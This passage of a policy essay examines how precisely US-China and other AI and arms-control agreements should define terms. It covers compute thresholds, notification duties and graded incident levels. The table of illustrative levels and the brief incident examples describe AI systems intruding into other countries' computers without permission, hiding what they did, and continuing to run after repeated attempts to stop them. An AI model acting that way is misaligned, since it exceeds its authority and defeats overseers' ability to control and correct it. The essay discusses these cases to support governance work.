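Governments can address the cases these tools miss by promising to tell each other before they do something the other might dispute. The 1997 agreements called for each side to announce where and when it would test certain interceptors against missiles, and which type it would use. Each side would also have stated every year whether it planned to build especially fast interceptors or test against targets with several warheads. The parties could have changed these statements at any time, but some critics in Washington feared the statements would become bans in practice, because no administration would want to start an argument with Russia by changing them.

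Early notice gives the other side time to object before anyone has spent much money or has a finished weapon to defend. It can also reveal something about motives, because a government that sincerely believes in its interpretation has less reason to hide its plans. But it isn't a reliable test, since a government deliberately exploiting a loophole may also announce its plans, as North Korea did before its 2012 satellite launch. That announcement at least gave the United States time to suspend its food aid.

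An agreement on military AI could require the United States and China to notify each other before deploying a weapon that can choose its own targets after launch. This would avoid an argument about whether such a weapon is under human control. But each government would have to reveal something about its most sensitive programs, and the two would still need to agree on which weapons count. A rule requiring notice of "anything the other side might dispute" wouldn't work, because a government that considers its weapon plainly legal wouldn't expect a dispute. The agreement should also say that silence after a notice doesn't mean consent. Otherwise, a government could send hundreds of notices and later claim that its rival had accepted whatever it failed to protest.

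### How draft AI agreements define their terms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that relies heavily on numbers. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. The first limit is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. The earlier example model, which counted as a frontier model under European rules but not under California's, would be nearly a hundred times over that limit. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but applying its limits would not require anyone to decide whether a particular model was superintelligent.

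The draft also requires monitoring for groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which makes the compute limit easier to enforce. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach 10^24 operations. To get there sooner, a developer would need a cluster large enough to require monitoring.

An international technical body could change the limits as training methods improved, so that they didn't go out of date so quickly. But the United States and China would have to trust the body with a decision that could shut down their leading companies' work. The draft also still contains some vague terms. For example, it would ban research that advances toward superintelligence, and a paper on cheaper training might count as such research or simply as a way to save money.

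Defining the technology carefully doesn't help much if the duties are vague. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which is open for signature, defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A state would have little room to argue that a large language model falls outside that definition. Most disputes would be about the duties, which are largely general, and the convention excludes defense altogether.

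Proposals for the US–China dialogue are less developed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants the two governments to define which "genuine security threats" from frontier AI would require steps to slow development. Agreeing on a definition before a threat arrives is a good idea, because neither government would yet know whose companies it would hurt. But the word "genuine" is too vague to settle disputes by itself, as "large" was in the Southland case.

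Chinese commentators have also asked for clearer terms. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls for "clearly defined, mutually applicable" arrangements on matters such as incident reporting. It also warns that the United States could present one-sided restrictions as arms control. This worry is reasonable, particularly for numerical limits. An equal cap on training compute, for example, would still favor whichever country had already trained its largest models.

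### Liu Chong's graded levels

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed that the United States and China start with a shared vocabulary for risk. Liu works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The Korean journalist 최 summarizes the proposal in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, based on a South China Morning Post report.

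Liu thinks AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. Governments, companies and researchers would need to agree on how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of model behavior count as a security incident, and when rising risk should make a developer slow or stop training. Neither the US nor China would have to share its core technology or its models' parameters, and the arrangement should survive if their competition got worse.

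Liu's summary doesn't spell out the levels, but a simple version might look like this:

| Level | What the AI system did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strayed from its task without affecting outsiders | The developer records it |
| 2 | Entered the other country's computers without permission | The government gives notice within five days |
| 3 | Also tried to hide what it had done | The governments talk the same day |
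| 4 | Kept operating after repeated attempts to stop it | The developer pauses training of similar models |

If the victims had been in the other country, the Medicare access would probably be at level 2 and the Hugging Face intrusion at level 3. A dispute about whether an event was an "incident" would become a dispute about its level, which is easier to tolerate. A government may hesitate to accuse its rival of crossing a red line, because it would then have to act drastically, but it can ask for a level 2 notice without starting a crisis. In the payoff model, using levels raises the chance of a response while making each response milder.

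But a four-level scale has three boundaries, and a government could try to interpret each of them in its own favor. "Tried to hide" at level 3 is no clearer than many of the terms the scale is meant to replace. The government that had the accident would also usually classify it first. Japan did this with the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, using the international scale for nuclear accidents, which runs from 1 to 7. It first rated the disaster at level 4, then at level 5, and didn't raise it to level 7 until a month after it began. Japan may have been learning more about the damage, but a government that wanted to delay would give the same explanation.

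The proposal still contains a fixed line. Under Liu's third question, developers must stop training at some point, and the governments would have to agree on when. He also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about risks because many of their best models are closed. That may be fair, but it would put most of the early burden on the American side. Another Chinese researcher, Dong Ting of Tsinghua, wrote in 2025 that states and companies promote definitions of AI risk that suit their own interests. She regards this competition as part of learning to deal with an uncertain technology, not just an obstacle.

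Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends much the same order as Liu. The two sides would first exchange information about assessing and reducing risks, and would consider red lines only after rebuilding some trust. It is encouraging that Chinese and American specialists agree on this order, although it would leave any real restriction for later.

### What precision costs

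The case against precise wording is strong. Precise terms can take years to negotiate. The talks on interceptor speeds took almost four years, and the result never took effect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear. If he is right, insisting on a definition of "incident" could have meant no channel at all.

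Precision can also expose secrets. To reassure Russia about American theater missile defenses, the United States agreed to share details such as the size and highest demonstrated speeds of its interceptors. Russia could also learn a good deal about which programs the Americans cared about from the speed limits they rejected during negotiations. Similarly, a government that resisted a limit of 10^26 operations but readily accepted one of 3 × 10^26 would reveal to its rival roughly what its companies planned to train next.

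Precise terms also go out of date. The 1,400-kilometer benchmark took about twenty years to become absurd, but the European compute threshold was under pressure within three. And a precise limit permits everything below it. Developers who know that the limit is 10^26 can plan a model that stops just short of it, and nobody has grounds to object.

Some of these drawbacks matter more than others. Negotiators can reduce the problem of outdated terms with annexes and expiry dates. Marking out what is allowed is often the purpose of a precise limit. The United States, for example, asked for the speed limits so that its engineers could work without a legal dispute over every test. Delay matters less if the governments sign the easy parts first. Secrecy is the hardest problem to reduce, particularly for military AI, because the facts that would settle an argument about human control are the ones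 both armed forces most want to hide.

Negotiators' effort is best spent defining the words that determine who must give something up. Leaving "benefits" undefined does little harm in a sentence about what the dialogue may discuss. But a promise to hold back a weapon or an AI model needs defined terms, because the other side can do anything allowed by the loosest reading it can defend.

### When to sign a vague text

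A vague first agreement is worth having if it mainly gets people talking and neither side gave anything up to get it. The September statements meet both conditions. If China interpreted "incident" very narrowly, the United States would be no worse off than before the channel existed, apart from some false confidence, and the same would be true for China if the United States did so. Such a text may also give officials a place to raise complaints and a reason to develop the rules they lack at home.

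A government that makes a concrete concession in return for a vague promise can end up worse off than if it had made no agreement. Suppose the United States loosened its chip controls in exchange for a Chinese promise to keep military AI "under human control". The chips could be in China before the two governments discovered that they disagreed about whether giving an officer eight seconds to approve a strike counts as human control. China would take the same risk if it shared details of its unrepaired security flaws in return for an American promise to report "serious" incidents.

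Before signing, each government could assume that its rival will immediately adopt the most convenient reading it can plausibly defend. If the agreement would still be acceptable, the vagueness is tolerable. France could arguably have accepted Resolution 1441 on that basis, but Southland should have rejected its agreement because it had given up a radar of its own.

If governments want an agreement but can't yet agree on what a term means, they can sign the vague term with a deadline for defining it. A deadline alone favors whichever side moves faster. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons was due to last only five years, and by the time the Americans got their definition of a heavy missile, the Soviet SS-19 was already in its silos. So the governments would also need to refrain from the disputed conduct until they agreed on a definition, and to name a few examples of what that conduct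 included. For an AI agreement, that could mean keeping a particular kind of drone out of service for a year while officials worked out what "control" required.
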